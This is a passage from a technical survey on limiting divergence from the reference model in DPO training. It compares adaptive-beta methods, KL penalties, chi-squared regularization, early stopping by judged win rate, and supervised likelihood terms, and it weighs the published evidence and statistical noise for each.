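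This rule mostly responds to how a batch's margins differ from those of recent batches. It does not track divergence, or even the growth of the margin. $M_0$ is a moving average, so it rises as the margins grow. If $\bar M$ rises steadily from 0 to 2 over 700 steps, $M_0$ lags by about nine steps' growth, and beta stays near 0.102. If $\bar M$ rises to 20 instead, beta is still only about 0.115.

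Wu and colleagues describe a higher beta as making updates more cautious, but it may not have that effect either. The weight on a pair's gradient, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, increases with beta until $\beta\Delta$ reaches about 1.28. Early in training, when margins are small, β-DPO therefore gives the easier batches more influence.

The formula also sets no lower limit on beta. If a batch average falls more than $1/\alpha$ below $M_0$, beta becomes negative and the loss favours the rejected responses, so an implementation needs a floor. Setting beta separately for each pair makes such extremes more likely, which may help explain why the pair-level version did badly. On a mixture with 40% easy pairs, its win rate was 17%, compared with 29% for standard DPO and 35% for β-DPO.

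**The built-in filter.** β-DPO trains on only 80% of each batch. It draws these pairs at random without replacement, with weights

$$p(M_i)\propto \exp\left(-\frac{(M_i-M_0)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

where $s$ is a moving estimate of the standard deviation of $M_i$. A pair two standard deviations from the average has about one seventh of an average pair's weight. The filter tends to drop very easy pairs and pairs that the policy ranks strongly against the label, which may be mislabelled.

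On Anthropic-HH, the win rate of Pythia-2.8B was 51.5% with standard DPO, 53.4% with the filter alone, 55.2% with adjusting beta alone, and 57.1% with both. For the 410M model, the filter helped more than adjusting beta. On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 21.0% to 23.6% for Mistral-7B and from 40.4% to 43.4% for Llama 3 8B, although Mistral's raw win rate fell slightly. Wu and colleagues report no KL measurements, so these gains could come from a different distance from the reference model, better quality at a given distance, or both.

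### Testing a slightly different beta for each pair

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* presents ε-DPO, which tests whether a slightly smaller or larger beta would separate the two responses in a pair more clearly. The candidates are $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon$ usually 0.01. ε-DPO uses the logit mixing described in the previous section to approximate a model trained at each candidate, with a weight of $1+\varepsilon$ for the smaller beta and $1-\varepsilon$ for the larger.

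Let $z(w)$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the mixture with weight $w$. The beta for the pair is

$$\tilde\beta=\begin{cases}\beta/(1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } z(1+\varepsilon)>z(1)>z(1-\varepsilon)\\ \beta/(1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } z(1+\varepsilon)<z(1)<z(1-\varepsilon)\\ \beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

After each update, the average $\tilde\beta$ in the batch becomes the beta for the next step.

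For a small $\varepsilon$, the outcome depends on the slope of $z$ at $w=1$. Raising $w$ adds each token's log-ratio to its log-probability, and renormalizing subtracts the policy's average log-ratio at that position, which is the KL divergence there. Summing over the tokens gives

$$z'(1)=\Delta-\bigl[K(y_w)-K(y_l)\bigr],\qquad K(y)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\bigr)$$

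A positive slope lowers beta and a negative one raises it. KL enters the test only as a difference between two responses from the dataset, so $K$ cancels if it is the same along both, whether that is 40 nats or 400. ε-DPO therefore cannot detect that a policy has exceeded its budget.

The formula also suggests that pairs with large margins will usually get a smaller beta, the opposite of β-DPO's rule. In the paper's measurements on Anthropic-HH, pairs whose test indicated a smaller beta did have larger average margins.

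Small changes to beta can add up over a run. Suppose the share of pairs for which the rule lowers beta exceeds the share for which it raises beta by 20 percentage points. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, beta then falls by about 0.2% per step, dropping from 0.01 to about 0.004 over the 480 or so steps of an UltraFeedback epoch. The rule doesn't stop lowering beta at a chosen divergence. In tests on Llama 3 8B, a larger $\varepsilon$ made both KL(reference || policy) and the AlpacaEval 2 score grow faster.

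ε-DPO needs no additional forward passes, because DPO already runs both models on every pair. It does need the complete next-token logits. Standard DPO can save one reference log-probability per response before training and then unload the reference model. Saving full logits for UltraFeedback would take roughly 22 terabytes, assuming 300-token responses, a 150,000-token vocabulary and 32-bit precision.

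**Win rate against KL on Anthropic-HH.** The most relevant experiment compares ε-DPO with standard DPO and two versions of TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. The researchers made the initial reference model by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B on the chosen responses in Anthropic-HH. They then trained 16 models for one epoch each, using every method at betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. They sampled responses from these models at temperature 1 and used PairRM, a small preference model, to compare the samples with the dataset's chosen responses.

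Both versions of TR-DPO moved further from the reference than the other methods, and neither matched ε-DPO's win rate at the same KL. ε-DPO's best win rate was also higher than DPO's. The paper plots these results without listing the values.

This is the best evidence that an adaptive beta can improve quality at a given divergence, but it supports a narrower claim about DPO than about TR-DPO. ε-DPO's higher peak does not mean that it beats DPO at every KL. Each method has only four points, with no reported repeats, and all the runs used the same learning rate. The paper also does not state the direction of the KL for this comparison. If it is KL(reference || policy), as in the Llama 3 tests, the curves do not show the quantity that a divergence budget limits.

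**Chat benchmarks.** The paper also reports these scores for Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback prompts:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | Not reported |
| TR-DPO, periodic replacement | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
| TR-DPO, gradual averaging | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

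Only the ε-DPO scores come from the paper's own training runs, which included a search over four learning rates and three values of $\varepsilon$. The other scores come from earlier papers, and comparing scores this way can be misleading. For Mistral-7B, the paper lists a length-controlled win rate of 26.8% for standard DPO, but Wu and colleagues measured 21.0% in what they describe as the same setup. That gap is more than twice β-DPO's gain over DPO on that model. ε-DPO's score of 35.6% is still well above both baselines.

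### A controller with a KL target

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, proposes DualLoop-DPO, which adjusts beta in response to both uncertainty and KL. The fast loop raises beta when the entropy $\tilde H$ of a batch is high, and the slow loop changes the underlying beta according to a smoothed KL estimate:

$$\beta_{\text{total}}=\beta_{\text{base}}(1+4\tilde H),\qquad \beta_{\text{base}}\leftarrow\beta_{\text{base}}\exp\left(0.01\cdot\frac{K_{\text{smooth}}-K_{\text{target}}}{K_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

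The base value starts at 0.1 and stays between 0.05 and 2. The target is 0.04, and the slow loop ignores deviations under 10%.

Unlike β-DPO and ε-DPO, this rule could in principle follow a budget. But Chai does not specify which responses the method uses to estimate KL, which direction it measures, or whether the target applies per token or per response. A target of 0.04 nats per response would allow almost no movement, while 0.04 nats per token would allow 12 nats over 300 tokens. If the estimate comes from the preference pairs, it has the flaws of any average over dataset responses. The paper also gives no final KL values, so it does not show that the controller met its target.

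When the smoothed KL is twice the target, the slow loop raises the base beta by only 1% per step. At that rate, beta takes about 70 steps to double, which is more than half of Chai's 120-step runs. The fast loop can multiply beta by up to five from one batch to the next if $\tilde H$ ranges from 0 to 1.

The two loops also rely on opposite effects of beta. The fast loop raises beta to strengthen learning on uncertain pairs, while the slow loop raises it to reduce drift, even though Chai warns that a high beta causes excessive drift. Raising beta can have either effect, depending on the size of the margins. In a short run with small margins, the slow loop could increase the divergence it is meant to limit.

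Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 UltraFeedback pairs with one random seed. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the results on 200 prompts. DualLoop-DPO won 86% of comparisons with fixed-beta DPO and 87% of those with the untrained model.

These win rates are hard to reconcile with an earlier test in the same study, where fixed-beta DPO beat the untrained model 92% of the time according to one judge and 84% according to the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a method that beats fixed-beta DPO 86% of the time should beat the untrained model about 98% of the time. The earlier test used only 50 prompts, but sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

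The size of the advantage over other adaptive methods also depended on the judge. DualLoop-DPO was preferred to β-DPO 91% of the time with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 64% with Gemini. The figures against ε-DPO were almost identical. On safety prompts from Anthropic-HH, every DPO variant did worse than the untrained model.

### Penalizing KL on fresh samples

A more direct approach is to add the missing KL term to the DPO loss. Song and colleagues do this in Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO):

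$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The DPO term uses the preference dataset, while the KL term uses new responses that the policy generates at each step, which need no labels or reward model. The KL penalty has weight $\lambda$.

HyPO samples two responses to each prompt. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their log-ratios of policy to reference probability, the estimated gradient of the KL for that prompt is

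$$\tfrac12\,(d_1-d_2)\,\bigl(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2|x)\bigr)$$

Minimizing the loss moves probability from the response with the higher log-ratio to the other one. This directly counters drift that the DPO loss does not constrain. In the first section's example with three responses and contradictory labels, all three policies had the same DPO loss. Adding the KL term makes the unchanged reference policy the only minimum.

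The penalty is better at preventing such drift than at reversing it. Once a policy puts 99.9% of its probability on one response, two samples from it will be identical about 99.8% of the time, which makes their log-ratios equal and the estimated gradient zero.

**The guarantee.** Song and colleagues' argument that DPO alone cannot bound the KL, described in the first section, also affects how much quality each method can guarantee. If the implicit reward has a mean squared error of $\epsilon$ on responses from the reference, the shortfall from the best possible RLHF objective is at most of order

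$$C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\epsilon}\ \text{ for DPO},\qquad C_{K}\sqrt{\epsilon}\ \text{ for HyPO with a hard limit}$$

$C_{\text{all}}$ is the largest ratio of policy to reference probability that any allowed policy can reach on any response. $C_K$ is the largest such ratio among policies whose KL is within a limit $K$, so it is never larger than $C_{\text{all}}$ and can be much smaller. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates this difference as a reason to combine offline preference data with online samples.

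The guarantee uses a limit of $K=2R'/\beta$, where $R'$ bounds the size of the reward. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a beta of 0.05, the limit is 40 nats. In practice $R'$ is unknown, so the experiments use a penalty with a fixed $\lambda$ instead of a hard limit.

Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR with a beta of 0.05, a $\lambda$ of 0.0001 and three random seeds. They used GPT-4 to judge 600 summaries.

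| Model and method | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO reduced KL by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, far more than the variation between seeds. It also kept the 2.8B model closer to the reference when the researchers extended training to five epochs.

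The higher win rates are weaker evidence that HyPO improves quality at a given KL. Standard DPO might have done as well at 27 or 49 nats with a larger beta or an earlier checkpoint, but the experiment does not include those runs. Such a small $\lambda$ suggests that much of DPO's movement away from the reference model did little to reduce its loss, because 18 nats of divergence add only 0.0018 to the HyPO loss if both terms are averages.

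On UltraFeedback, the researchers trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. HyPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 28.4% to 30.7%. Its MT-Bench score of 8.09 was close to the original model's 8.10, while DPO's fell to 7.75. But HyPO also penalized length by 0.02 per token in this experiment, equivalent to 6 nats for a 300-token response, so the gains could come partly from that penalty. The researchers do not report KL for these models.

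Generating responses at every step slows training. The summarization runs took 4 to 5 hours with HyPO and 1 to 2 hours with DPO. The chat run took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 hours with DPO.

**Turning the penalty into a limit.** A developer could adjust $\lambda$ to follow a budget $K$, much as Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the KL penalty in reinforcement learning:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda\,\exp\left(\eta\,\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}-K}{K}\right)$$

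where $\eta$ is a small constant. Raising $\lambda$ strengthens a gradient that points back towards the reference, which raising beta does not do. HyPO already generates the samples that the estimate needs. With 64 prompts, two responses each and the standard deviations assumed in the section on measurement, one step's estimate has a 95% interval of about ±3.6 nats. Averaging ten steps narrows it to about ±1.2, if the policy barely moves in that time. Song and colleagues kept $\lambda$ fixed, so their results do not show how well such a controller would work with DPO.

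### Replacing the KL penalty with a stronger one

A policy can stay within a KL budget and still produce some responses that are very unlikely under the reference. If it gives 1% of its probability to a response that the reference would produce once in a billion samples, that response adds only 0.16 nats to the KL. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a penalty for this reason and propose chi-squared preference optimization (χPO).

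They measure how well the reference covers a policy with the coefficient

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The coefficient $C^\pi$ is the average probability ratio, whereas KL is the average of the ratio's logarithm. The chi-squared divergence is $C^\pi-1$. In the example above, the unusual response adds 100,000 to the coefficient.

χPO combines a chi-squared penalty with the KL penalty. Let $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and let the total penalty be beta times the sum of the KL and half the chi-squared divergence. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

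$$r(x,y)=\beta\,(\rho+\log\rho)+c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels as $Z(x)$ does in DPO. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl[(\rho_w+\log\rho_w)-(\rho_l+\log\rho_l)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

χPO changes DPO only by replacing $\log\rho$ with $\rho+\log\rho$, so it requires no extra sampling. The change has a large effect when a response becomes more likely. $\rho+\log\rho$ reaches 10 when a response is about 8 times more likely than under the reference, while $\log\rho$ doesn't reach 10 until the response is about 22,000 times more likely.

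Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on that policy's coverage coefficient. For methods without χPO's protection, the amount depends on the worst coefficient among the policies the model could represent. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, so with enough data, χPO should never be much worse than its starting point. The proof assumes that the reference policy generated both responses in every pair and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Public datasets with responses from other models do not meet the first assumption.

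The new term has almost no effect when training makes both responses less likely, as DPO often does. In the earlier invented example, where the log-ratios were −5 for the chosen response and −22 for the rejected one, the DPO margin is 17 and the corresponding χPO quantity is 17.007. χPO also gives all three policies in the three-response example the same loss, because $y_1$ and $y_2$ have equal ratios. This is consistent with the guarantee, since sampling pairs from a uniform reference would soon produce comparisons with $y_3$, but a developer with a fixed dataset cannot treat χPO as a limit on realized KL.

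### Breadth of the evidence

| Method | Models trained | Preference datasets | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | At least 5, from 410M to 8B | 3 | GPT-4 models |
| ε-DPO | 3, from 2B to 8B | 2 | PairRM and GPT-4 models |
| DualLoop-DPO | 1, with 7B | 1, about 300 pairs | GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| HyPO | 3, from 1.4B to 8B | 2 | GPT-4 models |

Huang and colleagues tested χPO against DPO on TL;DR summarization, so its experimental support is much narrower than its theory.

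Chai's study independently tests β-DPO and ε-DPO, but it does not replicate their main results because it uses them only as baselines for DualLoop-DPO and does not compare either with standard DPO. The ε-DPO paper does not replicate β-DPO's result either, because it copies β-DPO's published score. It is unclear whether other groups have reproduced the results for DualLoop-DPO, HyPO or χPO.

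## Early stopping on held-out win rate

Early stopping requires no change to the DPO loss. The developer saves checkpoints during training and, among those whose KL divergence is within the budget, keeps the one with the highest held-out win rate. This enforces the budget more directly than beta does, because the developer measures the divergence before accepting a model. DPO runs can peak after about 25% of the data, so the developer needs to save some checkpoints early in the first epoch.

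The best checkpoint is hard to identify because the win rates of neighbouring checkpoints often differ by less than the noise, and some of a judge's biases favour later checkpoints whether or not they are better.

### The procedure

1. Set aside two groups of prompts that do not appear in the training data, one for choosing a checkpoint and one for a final test.
2. Save one response to each prompt from a fixed opponent, such as the reference policy.
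3. Save about ten checkpoints during the epoch, closer together near the start.
4. At each checkpoint, sample one response to every selection prompt at temperature 1. Use these responses to estimate both the KL from the original reference and the win rate.
5. Have the judge compare each response with the opponent's twice, swapping the order. If the two verdicts disagree, count half a win.
6. Rule out any checkpoint whose KL interval extends above the budget, then choose among the rest by win rate.
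7. Score the chosen checkpoint once on the test prompts.

Win rate is more sensitive to improvement when the opponent is of similar strength. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an improvement that raises a win rate from 50% to 60% would raise a 90% win rate only to 93%. With 500 prompts, the first change is about 4.5 times the standard error of a single win rate, and the second is about 2.3 times.

*Don't stop me now* (2026), which is not specific to DPO, distinguishes choosing a checkpoint after a full run from halting the run once the score stops improving. Halting is risky when the score is noisy. Even if the true win rate is rising by 1 point per checkpoint, an evaluation on 500 prompts will show a fall about one time in three. KL is a safer signal for ending a run. Rafailov and colleagues found that KL rose almost continuously in the Pythia experiments, so once a run is clearly over budget,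 later checkpoints are unlikely to return to it.

Validation loss takes fewer resources to compute than a judged win rate, but it is a poor substitute. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, with many combinations of beta and learning rate. On a scale from 0 (the best run) to 1 (the worst), the run with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks, and for the 0.6B model it was the worst run. Comparing only runs with the same beta did not make the loss reliable. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, also reject validation loss as a stopping criterion.

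The chosen response's log-ratio may be more useful for some tasks. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO settings on simulated customer-service tasks and finds this log-ratio more informative than the margin or accuracy. A fall in the probability of correct responses could matter more for an agent that must take particular actions than for a summarizer, which can word the same content in many ways.

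### An early checkpoint is not a short run

Many DPO recipes lower the learning rate during training. *OLMo* (2024), for example, describes a schedule that raises the rate linearly over the first 10% of training and then lowers it linearly to zero. A quarter of the way through, the rate is still 83% of its peak. A separate run on only that quarter of the data would have reached zero by then.

The early checkpoint's learning rate, summed over all steps so far, is also 50% higher than the short run's, so the checkpoint has probably moved further from the reference. Its most recent updates were still large, which makes its weights noisier. A developer who finds the best result at 25% of a long run can keep that checkpoint, but should not expect a new run on 25% of the data to reproduce it. The new run needs its own KL and win-rate measurements.

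The learning rate schedule also affects how to interpret the Pythia results. Rafailov and colleagues describe a 150-step warmup but don't mention any later decay. If the learning rate stayed constant after the warmup, their early checkpoints are equivalent to shorter runs on the same data. With a decaying schedule, the win rate could peak at a different point.

Early checkpoints can still help a developer eliminate weak settings. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings at about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size. But rankings can change quickly. For the 1.7B model trained on UltraFeedback, the correlation for chat benchmarks rose from 0.08 at about 20% of training to 0.72 at 30%. These figures compare different settings at the same step, so they do not show whether stopping there would have produced a better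 model than finishing the run.

### How much of a difference is noise

A win rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Near 50%, 500 prompts give a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a 3-point gap between checkpoints could easily be due to chance.

Using the same prompts for both checkpoints reduces the noise, because a prompt on which both win or both lose adds nothing to the difference. Let $b$ be the share of prompts on which only the first checkpoint beats the opponent, and $c$ the share on which only the second does. The standard error of the difference is then

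$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If $b$ is 14% and $c$ is 11%, the difference is 3 points, and its standard error with 500 prompts is 2.2 points instead of 3.2. A test at the 5% significance level would still detect a true 3-point difference only about 27% of the time. With the roughly 2,200 prompts calculated earlier, it would detect the difference 80% of the time.

The highest score also tends to be too high, because the checkpoint that earned it often did well by chance on the selection prompts. The table shows the average size of this overestimate when every checkpoint has a true win rate of 50%. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the checkpoints' errors, the value implied by the example above.

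| Checkpoints compared on 500 prompts | Excess in the best score, independent errors | Excess in the best score, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 48 | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |

The last row is for the grid suggested in the section on beta, which has 12 runs with four checkpoints each. The best checkpoint in that grid could appear 3.5 points better than the rest by chance alone. Real differences between checkpoints reduce this error but do not remove it.

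A final test set gives an unbiased win rate for the chosen checkpoint because the test prompts played no part in the choice. That no longer holds if the developer picks another checkpoint after seeing the test results. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.6 points. Scoring the reference policy and the last checkpoint on the same prompts helps show whether DPO improved the win rate and whether stopping early did. Measuring the chosen checkpoint's KL again is also useful, because ruling out checkpoints with high estimates favours those whose KL was underestimated by chance.

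When several checkpoints score within one paired standard error of the best, the one with the lowest KL is a sensible choice. The measured curves are fairly flat near their peak, so this choice should lower quality only slightly, and it leaves a margin below the budget.

### Biases that grow during training

A judge's bias affects the choice of checkpoint only if it helps some checkpoints more than others, so adding 3 points to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Length bias is a more serious problem because responses often get longer during DPO training, so a judge that favors long answers gives later checkpoints a growing advantage. *Olmo 3* reports that language-model judges tend to prefer longer responses, and that models trained on such preferences learn to write longer ones.

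Length-controlled win rates partly correct for this. AlpacaEval 2 fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from several factors, including the difference in length, then calculates the win rate as if the lengths were equal. The correction can change which model wins. In the previous section's Llama 3 8B results, TR-DPO with periodic replacement had a higher raw win rate than ε-DPO but a lower length-controlled one.

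Mahadik and colleagues found a larger disagreement when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with nine settings. The settings ranked in nearly the same order on three chat benchmarks, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95, but AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with all three. Only AlpacaEval 2 reported a length-controlled score, which might explain the disagreement. However, it also used a different opponent, and nine settings are too few to separate the two explanations.

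A length correction does not remove the judge's other biases, such as a preference for headings, lists or a confident tone. These biases matter most when the judge is the model that labelled the training data, or a closely related one. Training then moves the policy towards that model's preferences, which raises the win rate even where those preferences are mistaken.

A model can get a high benchmark score even when its answers are poor. In an extreme case, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that gave the same response to every prompt and still achieved high win rates on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. They designed that response to exploit the judge, which ordinary DPO training does not do. But choosing the best of many checkpoints is a mild form of optimization against the judge, so a high score should not be the only reason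 to keep a checkpoint.

### Checks beyond a single judge

The easiest additional check is a second judge from a different model family. Mahadik and colleagues scored the same responses with a Qwen3 judge and a Gemma 4 judge. For models of 1.7B parameters and above, the two judges' rankings of nine settings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. The trained models were also from the Qwen3 family, so this agreement suggests that bias towards the judge's own family did not determine the rankings. For the 0.6B model the correlation was −0.27, possibly because its responses differed too little for the judges to distinguish. Agreement also cannot reveal a bias that both judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

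Human evaluation can help find biases that the judges share, but a small study cannot rank similar checkpoints. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is 5 percentage points. Mahadik and colleagues recommend human assessment where two judges rank settings differently. These comparisons are more informative if some cover prompts on which the chosen checkpoint wrote much longer answers than the reference. The Olmo 3 developers selected the best checkpoint at each of several limits on response length, then chose among these using informal "vibe tests" and an analysis of performance against length.

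Capability tests can show damage that chat scores don't. For the 32B Olmo Instruct model, DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 42.2% to 69.7%, but the average safety-test score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. In the customer-service experiments, one overfitted DPO model scored 0.01 on banking tasks.

A developer should set a minimum score for each important capability and reject checkpoints that fall below it. An average score can hide a collapse in one area, and different settings often score best on different tests. In the Qwen3 experiments, the average correlation between rankings from pairs of capability benchmarks was between −0.10 and 0.27, depending on model size. For the 8B model, the learning rate with the best average on the capability benchmarks was ten times the one with the best average on chat benchmarks.

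Checking the variety of outputs is also useful. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) warns against choosing a model by its maximum reward alone. In its reinforcement learning runs, the spread of rewards dropped sharply during training, and the chosen checkpoint came from before the drop. A developer using DPO could watch for a similar loss of variety by sampling several responses to some of the selection prompts.

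### Evidence on training longer

The best-known evidence against stopping early comes from Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with a beta of 0.1. After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked the training pairs perfectly. They took this as a sign of strong overfitting, but their best model had trained for three epochs.

| DPO training after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
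|---|---|---|
| None | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| One epoch | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Three epochs | 7.34 | 90.6% |

The 4.5-point gain on AlpacaEval between one and three epochs is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of it could still come from bias in the judge, GPT-4, which scored the training responses and judged both benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours verbose answers and models trained on its own outputs, and this version of AlpacaEval did not correct for length.

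The result is consistent with the early peaks in the Pythia experiments, which occurred with small betas. Overfitting the training pairs also differs from overoptimization, because a model can rank every training pair correctly while its responses to new prompts are still improving. However, longer DPO training made Zephyr worse when supervised fine-tuning had lasted more than one epoch. Tunstall and colleagues did not report KL, so we don't know how far their best model had moved from its starting point.

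*OLMo* used three epochs of DPO in early 2024, and *Tulu 3* (2024) used one. More recent work often tunes the amount of DPO training, as the Olmo 3 developers did in their search over dataset sizes, described earlier. This approach varies the length of a complete run, so it avoids the unfinished learning-rate decay of an early checkpoint if the schedule is shortened to match. Some researchers instead fix the number of steps and tune the other settings. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained each model for 1,000 steps and chose beta and the learning rate on a separate evaluation set.

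The wrong criterion can also stop training too early. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes DPO runs of 200 or 300 steps in which the researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and chose among them by accuracy on development tasks. The paper's supervised fine-tuning runs show why they did not choose by loss. The lowest validation loss would have selected step 600 for every model, but two of the models were most accurate at the final checkpoint, step 1,396.

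These studies support tuning the length of training but do not establish a number of epochs or steps that works in general. None compares a stopped run with a full run at the same KL.

### What stopping cannot change

Early stopping can reduce realized divergence and give a better model than the end of an overtrained run. It does not improve quality at a given divergence, because it only selects a point on the path the run took. If one run has a win rate of 52% at 20 nats of KL and a second run, with better data, has 55% at the same KL, no choice of checkpoint from the first run will close that gap at 20 nats. Similarly, if the model starts to write needlessly long answers in the first few hundred steps, every later checkpoint may have the same fault.

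Barla and colleagues change the training method rather than the stopping point. Their method, PEPO, trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the preference data and combines them so that a response is likely only if every policy gives it a high probability. They report consistent improvements over DPO on three 7B or 8B models and good results on a 34B model, but the developer has to run several policies to generate each response.

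## Adding a supervised likelihood term

As the first section showed, the DPO loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Many developers counter this by adding a supervised negative log-likelihood (NLL) term on the chosen response. Several released models, including Llama 3, were trained this way. The NLL term usually keeps chosen responses likely, but it doesn't necessarily keep the policy close to the reference, and under some conditions it increases the divergence.

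### Why chosen responses become less likely

According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step should raise a response's likelihood if the response wins more often than the current model predicts. The likelihood of a response that wins every comparison should therefore keep rising. In practice it often falls, because one update to a neural network changes the probabilities of many responses at once.

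Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. For a single pair, a small SGD step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the chosen log-probability by about

$$\alpha\,k\,\bigl(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\bigr),\qquad k=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The first part comes from raising the likelihood of the chosen response. The second is a side effect of lowering the likelihood of the rejected one, and it is large when the two responses depend on the network's parameters in similar ways. If $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, the chosen response becomes less likely even though the loss improves. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also identifies similarity between the two responses as an important cause, which is one reason to filter out near-identical pairs. The paper finds that chosen responses in the test set become less likely too.

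*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning. Catastrophic displacement can happen even when a model trains on one prompt with single-token answers.

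Output can improve despite some displacement. In the Pythia experiments, win rates at first improved as the probability of the chosen responses fell. *AIPO* (2024) likewise reports that its variant of DPO improved a model while both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. The NLL term therefore counteracts a drop in likelihood that is sometimes harmless.

### What the term changes

The combined loss is

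$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

and its gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-(k+\lambda)\,g_w+k\,g_l$$

The supervised term adds $\lambda$ to the weight on the chosen response and leaves the weight on the rejected one unchanged. This changes the direction of a pair's DPO gradient, which beta can only scale.

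The table adds a second trained policy to the invented example from the first section. Both trained policies have a margin of 17 nats. Beta and $\lambda$ are both 0.1.

| Policy | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | DPO loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −38 | 0.69 | 4.69 |
| Both responses fall | −45 | −60 | 0.17 | 4.67 |
| Chosen response rises | −38 | −53 | 0.17 | 3.97 |

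Both trained policies have the same DPO loss. When the NLL term is added to the loss, the policy that made the chosen response less likely scores barely better than the untrained model, and the other trained policy scores clearly the best of the three.

The step formula above also gives the smallest $\lambda$ that stops the fall. With the NLL term, the chosen log-probability rises if

$$\lambda>k\left(\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2}-1\right)$$

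If $g_w\cdot g_l$ is 1.5 times $\|g_w\|^2$ and beta is 0.1, $k$ starts at 0.05 and $\lambda$ must exceed 0.025. As the margin grows, $k$ shrinks, and so does the minimum $\lambda$. But $\lambda$ stays constant, so the NLL term makes up a growing share of the update late in training.

### Two meanings of lambda

The loss above sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the chosen response. Many implementations divide this sum by the number of tokens, as Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) do in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also gives this averaged form. For a 300-token response, a $\lambda$ of 1 in the averaged form has the same effect as a $\lambda$ of about 0.0033 in the summed form.

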